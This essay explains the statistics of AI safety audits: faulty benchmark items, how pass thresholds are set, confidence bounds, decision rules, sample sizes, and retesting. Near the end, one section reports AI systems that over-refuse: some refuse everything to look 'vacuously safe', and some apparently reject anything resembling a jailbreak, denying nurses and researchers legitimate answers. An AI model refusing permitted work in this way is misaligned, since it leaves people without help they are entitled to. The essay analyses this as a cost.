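Test items can also be faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular test of programming skill. An automated review classed 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) as broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers classed 249 (34.1 per cent) as broken. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30 per cent. Only five months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which was contaminated. OpenAI has now withdrawn that recommendation. SWE-bench Pro measures capability rather than safety, but OpenAI relies on tests of this kind for decisions under its safety framework.

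Some tasks lower scores by rejecting correct programs for lacking details that the instructions never mention, and others raise scores by accepting programs that do only part of the job. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But if 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would get only 70 per cent from them, so at least 10 points of that 80.3 came from broken tasks. The model's pass rate on the sound tasks could have been anything from 72 to 100 per cent, so an auditor could not tell whether it met a threshold of 85 per cent.

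The same arithmetic applies to a refusal test. The invented assistant answered 38 of 1,000 prohibited requests, or 3.8 per cent, against a limit of 5 per cent. Suppose some requests were so garbled that any system would have refused them. These make the assistant look safer than it is, so the auditor should remove them. Removing 240 of them raises the rate to 38 out of 760, or exactly 5 per cent, and removing one more puts the assistant in breach. If instead 30 of the 38 answers were to harmless requests included by mistake, removing those requests lowers the rate to 8 out of 970, or 0.8 per cent.

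Auditors may disagree on how many items are faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's category is broader because it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. If similar shares of the assistant's requests were garbled, the assistant would stay within its limit at the separate audit's rates but exceed it at OpenAI's, reaching 5.2 to 5.8 per cent.

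It is best to look for faulty items before running the test, because anyone who removes them afterwards can see which removals would improve the result. OpenAI partly guarded against this by having its engineers judge each task from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before they looked at the models' attempts. But they reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. The automated review was also worse than the engineers at spotting tasks that were too easy to pass, finding them in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, compared with the engineers' 9.4 per cent. In a safety test, the equivalent fault is a request that any system would refuse, which is the fault a developer has least reason to report.

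## How the minimum level can be set

Even a fully specified metric needs a minimum level, and few developers have published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. (xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks like a threshold of this kind, so the scoring may rest on an earlier version of its framework.) Eight of the twelve also scored 10 per cent or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, which tend to rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift".

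The situation was similar in summer 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that only five of the nine companies it grades had published frameworks, and that the thresholds in them were "rarely quantitative". It advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so it doesn't reflect xAI's removal of both its numerical limits just under four weeks later.

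A definite minimum level can come from the developer's own claims, the performance of other systems, expert judgement, or a calculation of how much harm is tolerable. Most proposals combine these sources.

### The developer's own claim

A developer has little reason to object when the minimum level is a figure it claimed itself. It knows the system better than anyone else, and its customers may have relied on the claim. A shortfall also means that either the claim was wrong or the system has got worse. *Governance-as-Code* describes an advisory chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document index three times in six weeks. Over that period the chatbot's rate of invented answers rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, and the operator never reassessed the system.

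The paper's rule for setting a required pass rate starts from the provider's claim in its technical documentation and allows for some decline, but only down to a floor:

required level = the larger of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated decline)

Suppose a developer claims that its system refuses 97 per cent of prohibited requests, the tolerated decline is 2 percentage points, and the floor is 93 per cent. The required level is then 95 per cent. If another developer claims 90 per cent, subtracting the tolerance gives 88 per cent, which is below the floor, so its required level is 93 per cent. The second developer has to do better than it claimed, but its required level is still lower than the first developer's.

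A developer therefore benefits from claiming less than its system achieves. If the developer with the 97 per cent system claims 95 instead, its required level falls from 95 to 93, and on a test of 1,000 requests it may answer 70 instead of 50. Claiming less than 95 does not lower the required level further, because the floor already applies. A developer that can choose its own tolerance can also lower the level to 93 by claiming 97 with a tolerated decline of 4 points.

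Commercial pressure partly counters this, because a company that advertises a low refusal rate for dangerous requests will look worse than its rivals. The rule also requires the claim, the tolerance and the floor to be recorded with their sources, so an assessor can challenge each of them. But only the floor limits a developer willing to look mediocre. *Governance-as-Code* acknowledges that both the floor and the tolerance are currently based on expert judgement.

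### Comparison with other systems

If other companies' systems already refuse 98 per cent of prohibited requests, a developer can't easily argue that that rate is impossible. Setting the minimum by comparison requires no estimate of harm, and the minimum rises as the field improves.

The best-developed example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It sends a system harmful prompts and counts the responses that violate a written standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most grades depend on how the system's violation rate compares with that of a reference. The reference combines the results of the two safest open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The right-hand column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference had a hypothetical violation rate of 4 per cent.

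| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1%, whatever the reference does | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times | Over 12% |

A grade becomes a threshold only when somebody requires it, for example by accepting nothing below Good. The violation rate needed to pass can then change even if the system does not. A system with a violation rate of 3 per cent is Good against a reference rate of 4 per cent. If the reference rate falls to 1 per cent, the system's rate is exactly three times the reference. *AILuminate* (2025), the benchmark's technical paper, grades a ratio of exactly 3 as Poor. The website reserves Poor for "more than 3x", which would make the system Fair, so an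 auditor would need to know which text applies.

The choice of reference also matters. In October, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported jailbreak tests that still used the AILuminate safety benchmark, by then at version 1.4, as their baseline. For these tests, MLCommons counted models of up to 31 billion parameters as "accessible", the category that supplies the reference for the safety grades. If the safety benchmark adopted the same definition, its reference could change, and so could every grade except Excellent.

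The main objection to setting the minimum relative to other systems is that those systems may be unsafe too. A grade of "Good" on AILuminate means a system is competitive with the current state of the art, which may be poor, or good only in easy conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a classification of compliance gaps under the EU AI Act, treats a criterion such as "better than baseline" as a missing threshold because it sets no absolute level of acceptance.

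Comparing developers with one another can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. This reasoning may be correct for each company individually, but if all of them follow it, one careless release lowers the standard for everyone. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute saw the same incentive for a race to the bottom. The Excellent grade avoids this problem because it has an absolute limit, and a regulator could also set an absolute maximum for a passing grade such as Good.

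### Expert judgement

Experts can set a level when there is no useful claim, comparison or incident record to start from. They can also consider things a formula leaves out, such as a safeguard that scores well but depends on one overworked team. For the Future of Life Institute's index, for example, seven specialists read the evidence on each company and grade the areas they know from A to F with no fixed weights, and the institute averages the grades.

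Nobody can reproduce such a grade, which is a problem for an audit. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. A company that receives a C for its safety framework can read the reviewers' criticisms, but it cannot calculate which change would have earned a B. That is acceptable for an index meant to inform the public, but a non-compliance line needs a number that the experts fix in advance.

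Even a threshold set in advance may have little justification. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's work on biological protocols. Before the trials, the company set its threshold at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 improved the work 1.82 times, and its successor, Opus 4.5, 1.97 times. Choosing the number in advance stopped Anthropic from adjusting it when the result came so close, which is valuable, but it doesn't explain why help becomes alarming at 2 times and not at 1.8.

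Experts do better when they estimate the parts of a problem separately and give ranges. In a Delphi study, each expert estimates alone, sees the group's answers and then revises. An analyst can combine the ranges by simulation and show how much of the total uncertainty comes from each part. This makes disagreement visible, but it can't show which expert is right about events that have never happened.

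### Working back from tolerable harm

A developer could instead decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate the failure rate that would keep harm below that amount. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. None of the twelve companies did so. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

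Anterola and colleagues try to supply the missing calculation for thresholds that all frontier companies could share. For misuse of AI, they start from:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API (a paid connection for other companies' software) and far less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers. It is 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

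#### Cyberattacks

The cyber calculation begins with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. The paper divides this among ten types of attack and estimates how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add to each. For password phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 per cent more with it. If 12 per cent of the extra attempts succeed, at $10,000 each, they add $19.2 billion a year. The ten types together add $67.9 billion a year under public API access.

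The paper compares this total with $1 billion, the damage at which California's law counts a single incident as catastrophic. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. In the model, ordinary safety filters leave $39.3 billion of added harm, while restricting access to vetted customers leaves $0.32 billion.

These figures are much less reliable than they look. The researchers say they guessed the factors for each kind of release, and they fitted the figures for the ten types of attack to the $500 billion total. The $1 billion benchmark is also an awkward comparison, because it refers to one incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from a huge number of small crimes. A law's definition of a catastrophe also doesn't establish how much harm is tolerable in a year. The conclusion about public access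 is more reliable, because the added harm is still $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion worldwide.

The total is also a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A model that never completed the paper's main hacking test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would still add $49.9 billion in estimated harm, nearly three-quarters of the figure for Mythos Preview. Most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, which the test doesn't measure.

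Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on the simulated attack rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. This is a capability threshold, so crossing it would not itself be a breach.

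The proposed rule is stricter than its description suggests. It takes effect when the lower end of a confidence interval around the completion rate is above zero, a condition meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. But with the interval the paper specifies (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero after any success, so one completion in ten attempts would trigger the rule.

#### Biological weapons

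The same method produces no number for biology. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat the modern base rate as effectively zero. Experts would therefore have to estimate all three terms in the formula by imagining attacks, with no outcomes to check their estimates against.

There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated network. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, so a model that makes planning much easier adds little risk if obtaining or delivering the agent remains very hard. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. None combines coverage of all six stages, validation across companies and room for better models to score higher.

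The paper can therefore only describe what a future threshold would look like. For example, safeguards could become mandatory when at least a tenth of simulations show a model at least doubling the chance of success, with the gain concentrated in the hardest stages. The estimates needed to run those simulations don't exist yet. Not publishing a number seems right, because a precise limit built on three unobservable quantities would seem more authoritative than it was.

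#### Automated AI research

For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm. The threshold is met when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The figure comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's policy refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress. At five times the usual pace, three months produce fifteen months of progress, twelve more than usual. A year at double the pace also produces twelve extra months.

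By this test, Mythos Preview fell well short. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year.

The threshold is meant to be a minimum that every company has already implicitly accepted, so it compares a company with its peers rather than assessing safety. The test also measures only progress made before the new model was available to help. Because it relies on release dates, a company could stay under the limit by delaying a launch, unless outsiders can check when the model was ready.

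### A worked limit and how easily it moves

The harm formula can also run in reverse to give a maximum answer rate:

maximum answer rate = tolerated harm ÷ (attempts × expected harm per answered attempt)

A hypothetical system receives 10,000 dangerous requests a year. Each request it answers causes $1 million of expected harm, perhaps because 1 in 1,000 leads to $1 billion of damage. Answering all of them would cause $10 billion of expected harm. If society will tolerate $50 million a year from this system, the system can answer at most 0.5 per cent of the requests, or 1 in 200. A limit of 1 in 20, the level that xAI once used, would imply $500 million of expected harm a year.

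The result depends entirely on numbers that nobody knows well.

| Change to the assumptions | Maximum answer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 1 in 20 |
| 100,000 attempts a year | 1 in 2,000 |
| $100,000 of expected harm per answer | 1 in 20 |
| $10 million of expected harm per answer | 1 in 2,000 |
| $500 million tolerated | 1 in 20 |
| All three inputs more lenient by a factor of 3 | About 1 in 7 |
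| All three inputs stricter by a factor of 3 | About 1 in 5,400 |

An error of a factor of 3 is modest here. The cybercrime estimate that Anterola and colleagues use has a tenfold range, and their paper gives both 60 per cent and 8.4 per cent as the chance that one kind of network attack succeeds. It also matters whether the $50 million covers harm from one developer or from all of them. If ten developers each receive the same allowance, the total is $500 million.

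This sort of calculation can help expose a limit that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it can't choose between 4 and 5 per cent. It also shows what a developer must believe to defend its number. In this example, a developer that prefers 1 in 20 has to argue that there are a tenth as many attempts, that each answer does a tenth of the harm, or that society should accept ten times as much harm. Outsiders can examine those claims, but they can't examine a bare statement that the developer considers 1 in 20 appropriate.

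### Fixed levels and levels that tighten

A fixed level is easy to plan for, and it lets an auditor compare this year's result with last year's. But it allows more harm as use grows. If dangerous attempts double every year, keeping expected harm at $50 million means cutting the limit from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 and then to 1 in 800. Better safeguards elsewhere, such as wider screening of DNA orders, could justify loosening the limit.

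A level tied to other systems tightens automatically when those systems improve, but developers can't know in advance where it will be. They could pass in March and fail in September with an unchanged product. A published schedule avoids this. It could, for example, allow 1 failure in 200 for systems released in 2027 and 1 in 400 for those released in 2028. But the schedule may turn out to be too slow, or may require something no one knows how to build.

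A minimum level that changes over time can become looser. Under the *Governance-as-Code* rule, a developer that restates its claim after every release could claim 97 per cent, fall to 95, then claim 95 and fall to 93, without ever failing. Requiring each new claim to be at least as high as the last would prevent this. Anterola and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their test of AI progress by fixing the period that defines the normal trend. If the trend were recalculated every year, steady acceleration would keep raising it, and progress might never count as unusually fast.

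A fixed minimum that can be tightened on a published schedule seems best for most safety metrics. Auditors can then hold a developer to its own claim if that claim is stricter than the minimum, but never if it is looser.

### The cost of refusing too much

A system can meet any maximum answer rate by refusing everything. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability. Their jailbreak tests suggest a reason for this, since three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Those systems may be robust, or they may have learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

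Over-refusal also harms people, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose or a researcher trying to secure a laboratory. Suppose that cutting the rate at which a system answers harmful requests from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 makes it refuse an extra 60,000 legitimate questions a year, at an average cost of $100 each. The stricter limit then costs $6 million a year. If there are 10,000 harmful requests a year and the expected harm per answer is $1 million, the limit prevents $450 million of harm and is clearly worth having. If the expected harm per answer is only $10,000, it prevents $4.5 million and does more harm than good.

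The case for a very low limit on harmful answers is strongest for mass-casualty weapons and much weaker for requests whose worst outcome is minor. In either case, the audit also needs a maximum refusal rate for legitimate requests about the same subjects. xAI could have set one using the benign questions in its biology and chemistry benchmark, but its limit applied only to the restricted questions, so a system that refused every question would have passed.

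## Deciding pass or fail when the score is a sample

Even with a fully specified metric and a threshold, an auditor has to judge from a sample. The invented chat assistant answered 38 of 1,000 prohibited requests. Its score of 3.8 per cent is only an estimate of its true rate, the share it would answer of all the prohibited requests people might send.

An unlucky sample, like a faulty grader, can pass a system whose true rate misses the threshold (a false pass) or fail one whose true rate meets it (a false fail). JCGM (2012), a guide from the international joint committee on measurement guidance, calls the risk of a false pass "consumer's risk" and the risk of a false fail "producer's risk". For a test of a given size, changing the pass rule to make one error rarer makes the other more common. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences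 of a wrong decision.

### Confidence bounds

A confidence bound expresses how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the score. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the highest true rate at which a score this low would still turn up at least 5 per cent of the time. If that bound is below the limit, a system that really broke the limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of scoring so well. For a test of *n* independent items, the usual approximation is:

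upper bound = score + 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *n*)

xAI's Grok 4.1 had a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent on the MASK benchmark, against a limit of 50. If the 1,000 questions are independent, the upper bound is 49 plus 2.6, or about 51.6 per cent. The lower bound, which subtracts the same margin, is about 46.4. The true rate could easily be on either side of the limit.

At low failure rates the approximation gives an upper bound that is slightly too low, so auditors should use the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound, which most statistical software can calculate. For the assistant's 38 answers in 1,000, the exact one-sided 95 per cent bound is just under 5 per cent. The upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval is about 5.2 per cent, because that interval allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The assistant therefore meets its 5 per cent limit only if "95 per cent confidence"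 refers to the one-sided bound, so the decision rule has to specify which version applies.

Neither bound allows for a grader that misreads replies. A larger sample doesn't remove that error, so the auditor should correct for it first.

### Three decision rules and the burden of proof

Decision rules differ mainly in how they treat results close to the limit. The table shows where three of them separate pass from fail. In it, "proof" means a one-sided bound at 95 per cent confidence.

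| Decision rule | 50% limit, 1,000 questions | 5% limit, 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail only on proof of a breach | Fails at about 52.6% or more | Fails at 63 answers or more |
| Use the score itself | Fails at 50% or more | Fails at 51 answers or more |
| Pass only on proof of compliance | Passes at about 47.4% or less | Passes at 38 answers or fewer |

Grok 4.1's score of 49 per cent passes unless the rule requires proof of compliance, in which case the result is "not shown". To pass under that rule, the model would have needed a score of about 47.4 per cent, or 49 per cent on a test of about 6,800 questions. Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's coding model, scored 71.9 per cent. The lower bound on its score is about 69.6 per cent, so it fails under all three rules.

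A rule that fails a system only on proof of a breach puts the burden of proof on the auditor. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, gives the example of speeding tickets, where the police need high confidence that the driver broke the limit because the case may end up in court. The drawback for AI audits is that a weak test makes a non-compliant system more likely to pass. On a test of only 20 requests, it takes 4 answers to prove a breach of a 5 per cent limit, so a system that answered 3, or 15 per cent, would pass.

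A rule that requires proof of compliance puts the burden on the developer. A system can't pass a test of 20 requests even if it refuses every one, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. ILAC calls the margin between the limit and the worst passing score a guard band. For the assistant, it is 12 answers wide, from 50 down to 38.

Simple acceptance, or "shared risk", compares the score alone with the limit. If the measurement falls exactly on the limit, the chance that the true value is over it may be as high as 50 per cent. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. ILAC is more permissive. It notes that regulators often control the uncertainty by other means, such as requiring that the standard weights used to check a scale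 have errors no larger than a third of the scale's permitted error. The equivalent for an AI test would be a minimum number of items.

The next table gives the chance that a system avoids failing under the first rule, or passes under the other two, on the assistant's test of 1,000 requests with a 5 per cent limit.

| True answer rate | Fail only on proof of a breach | Use the score itself | Pass only on proof of compliance |
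|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 94% |
| 4% | Over 99% | 95% | 41% |
| 5% | 96% | 54% | 4% |
| 6% | 64% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 7% | 18% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Even the strictest rule does not guarantee that 95 per cent of the systems that pass are compliant. Suppose an auditor tests 100 systems, of which 10 have a true rate of 3 per cent and 90 are just over the limit. About nine of the compliant systems pass, but so do about four of the others, so nearly a third of the passes are false. The share of false passes depends on how many of the systems tested are over the limit, which the auditor rarely knows.

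A sensible compromise is to require proof both from a developer who claims a pass and from an auditor who alleges a breach. The assistant would pass with 38 answers or fewer, fail with 63 or more, and be rated "not shown" in between. ILAC describes a similar scheme that divides the middle into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". A single middle category seems safer for AI audits, since a company could easily omit "conditional" from its press release.

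### How many items a limit needs

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a fixed number of defects. The same arithmetic gives the minimum size of a useful safety test. A system with a true failure rate of 5 per cent has a probability of 0.95ⁿ of completing *n* independent items without a failure. At 59 items that probability drops below 5 per cent, so 59 items without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is no more than 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses 90 per cent confidence, which requires only about 45 items.

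The 59-item test rarely passes a bad system but often fails a good one. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time, far inside the limit, has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 59 items, and therefore the test. A longer test that allows a few failures can reject fewer good systems while still rarely passing a bad one.

| Failures allowed | Items needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1% does not pass |
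|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |

All four tests keep the chance of a false pass below 5 per cent. Spending more on items reduces only the developer's own risk, which is a good reason for the developer to bear that cost.

The number of test items required depends on how far the system's true failure rate is below the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, uses an example system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, and fixes both error rates before choosing the sample size. For a limit of 5 per cent, a system with a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent needs between 500 and 600 items for a 90 per cent chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 4 per cent needs roughly 3,700. A developer that wants a cheap audit therefore has to build a system whose true failure rate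 is well below the limit.

Strict limits need large tests even when the system never fails. After a test of *n* items with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A limit of 1 in 200 therefore takes 598 items without a failure, a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and a limit of 1 in 2,000 takes 5,990. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, would still have about a 26 per cent chance of failing the 2,995-item test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a limit of one failure in a billion, which takes about three billion runs to certify by sampling alone.

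Existing safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec, examines eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. A system with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of giving no harmful replies to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set. A clean result on AdvBench shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 174, which is useful for checking a limit of 1 in 100 but tells an auditor almost nothing about whether a system meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

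Kaur also offers a way to choose how much evidence to require, instead of defaulting to 95 per cent confidence. The amount depends on how much worse a false pass is than an unnecessary delay, and on the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. A regulator that considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds, needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Shifting them that far in favour of a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent takes 915 prompts without a failure, whereas supporting a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 299. The starting odds are a guess, but the regulator has to state them to do the calculation.

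For the rarest harms, no practical test is large enough. Showing that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent prompts without a failure, and Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible. Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence. That seems right for mass-casualty weapons, where a developer may have good reason to publish a very low limit but can't prove by sampling that its model meets that limit.

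### What the items represent

These numbers are valid only if the items are independent draws from the population the promise covers. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two things a test can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score.

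xAI's limit named MASK, so on a literal reading it concerned only the benchmark's own questions. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the randomness in a model's replies, since the same model can lie in response to a prompt on one run and not on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to these methods from a researcher at Anthropic, works through an example in which the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across questions. Random replies then account for two-thirds of the variance of a score based on one reply per question.

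If Grok 4.1's lies followed that pattern, the upper bound for the 1,000 fixed questions would be about 51.1 per cent. If xAI collected ten replies per question and the average was still 49 per cent, the bound for those questions would fall to about 49.7 per cent, which proves compliance on a literal reading. The bound for questions of the same kind in general would fall only to about 50.6 per cent, which does not. A promise about how a system treats its users covers more than the tested questions, so an auditor should normally use the bound for questions in general. NIST lets the evaluator choose but wants the choice stated.

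#### Repeated replies

Ten replies to each of 1,000 questions are not 10,000 independent results. An auditor who treated them as independent would calculate an upper bound of 49.8 per cent for Grok 4.1 and wrongly conclude that it complied on questions in general. Miller recommends averaging the replies to each question and calculating the error from the 1,000 averages. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, to get a steadier score. The model may behave differently at a lower temperature, so the auditor would be testing a configuration that customers don't use.

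Kaur shows how sampling several replies per prompt can obscure a published result. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful cases by prompt. Its model card reported four, a rate of 1.2 per cent. The rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience, can't be worked out from the card.

The number of replies needed per prompt depends on what the auditor wants to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict over 20 replies to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, and the paper recommends at least three replies per prompt. However, a majority verdict is a poor basis for a safety limit, because a system that answered every prohibited request 30 per cent of the time would be recorded as refusing almost all of them. *Evaluating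 LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the failure probability directly, and reports that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 replies per prompt.

Testing more requests usually makes the estimate of an overall answer rate more precise than collecting more replies to each request does. One reply to each of 10,000 different requests gives a tighter bound than ten replies to each of 1,000.

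#### Related items

Test writers often produce many versions of one request by rewording or translating it, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction reduces the number of items to an effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the assistant's 1,000 requests were 100 basic requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 1,000 ÷ 1.9, or about 526. The approximate upper bound for a score of 3.8 per cent rises to 5.2 per cent, so the same replies no longer prove compliance.

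The correction can be much larger. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for this grouping, which is equivalent to losing roughly nine-tenths of the questions. On a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. xAI's refusal test would have the same problem if it used translations of the same requests in its six languages.

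Tests with human attackers need similar care. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has carried out only one trial. Another independent trial requires starting again with a different attacker or a different random seed. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can handle grouped items and repeated replies, but only if the auditor records which results belong together.

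### Retesting until the system passes

A developer that can repeat a test until it gets a good result will eventually get one. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 5 per cent has just under a 5 per cent chance of completing a 59-item test without a failure. Over ten such tests with fresh items, its chance of doing so at least once is 39 per cent. Simple acceptance is even easier to exploit. A system with a true failure rate of 5.5 per cent has a 27 per cent chance of failing 5 per cent or less of 1,000 requests, and a 61 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

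The auditor can fix the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error between them. Two attempts at 97.5 per cent confidence keep the total chance of a false pass below 5 per cent, but each attempt then needs 72 clean items instead of 59. Alternatively, the auditor can combine the results of all attempts, using a bound that allows for repeated looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses an "anytime-valid" bound, which remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop but is somewhat wider than an ordinary bound.

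The rule for deciding pass or fail has to include the rule for when testing stops, because stopping early can amount to retesting. *CORE-RL* suggests adding test runs only while certification still looks feasible, which saves money on systems that are unlikely to pass. But an auditor who calculates an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every hundred requests, and stops as soon as it drops below the limit, gives the system many chances to pass by luck.

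A second test is legitimate when the developer has changed the system, because the changed system has a new true rate to estimate. The second test needs new items, and the earlier result should stay in the record of the earlier version.

### When a system has many metrics

Audits often cover several metrics, which raises the chance of at least one false fail. Suppose a system sits exactly at the limit on 20 independent metrics, with a 5 per cent chance of a false fail on each. The chance of no false fails is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. The risk is lower for systems well inside their limits and for systems whose metrics tend to rise and fall together.

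Averaging the metrics would reduce the noise but, like pooling test items, it can hide a serious failure. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time on 19 metrics and 60 per cent of the time on the twentieth has an average failure rate of just under 4 per cent. It passes a 5 per cent limit even if the twentieth metric measures help with nerve agents. Averaging is better suited to repeated measurements of one property. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes automated checks that block a release if any metric breaches its threshold. Blocking on any breach is the better rule for safety, provided the auditor controls the false fails.

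An auditor can demand stronger proof of each breach by dividing the 5 per cent chance of a false fail by the 20 metrics, which leaves 0.25 per cent for each. On the assistant's test, this raises the number of failing answers needed to prove a breach from 63 to 71. Catapang plans to use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a less strict correction that limits the expected share of alarms that are false. That suits an internal review that will investigate every alarm, but an auditor about to accuse a company in public should limit the chance of making even one false accusation.

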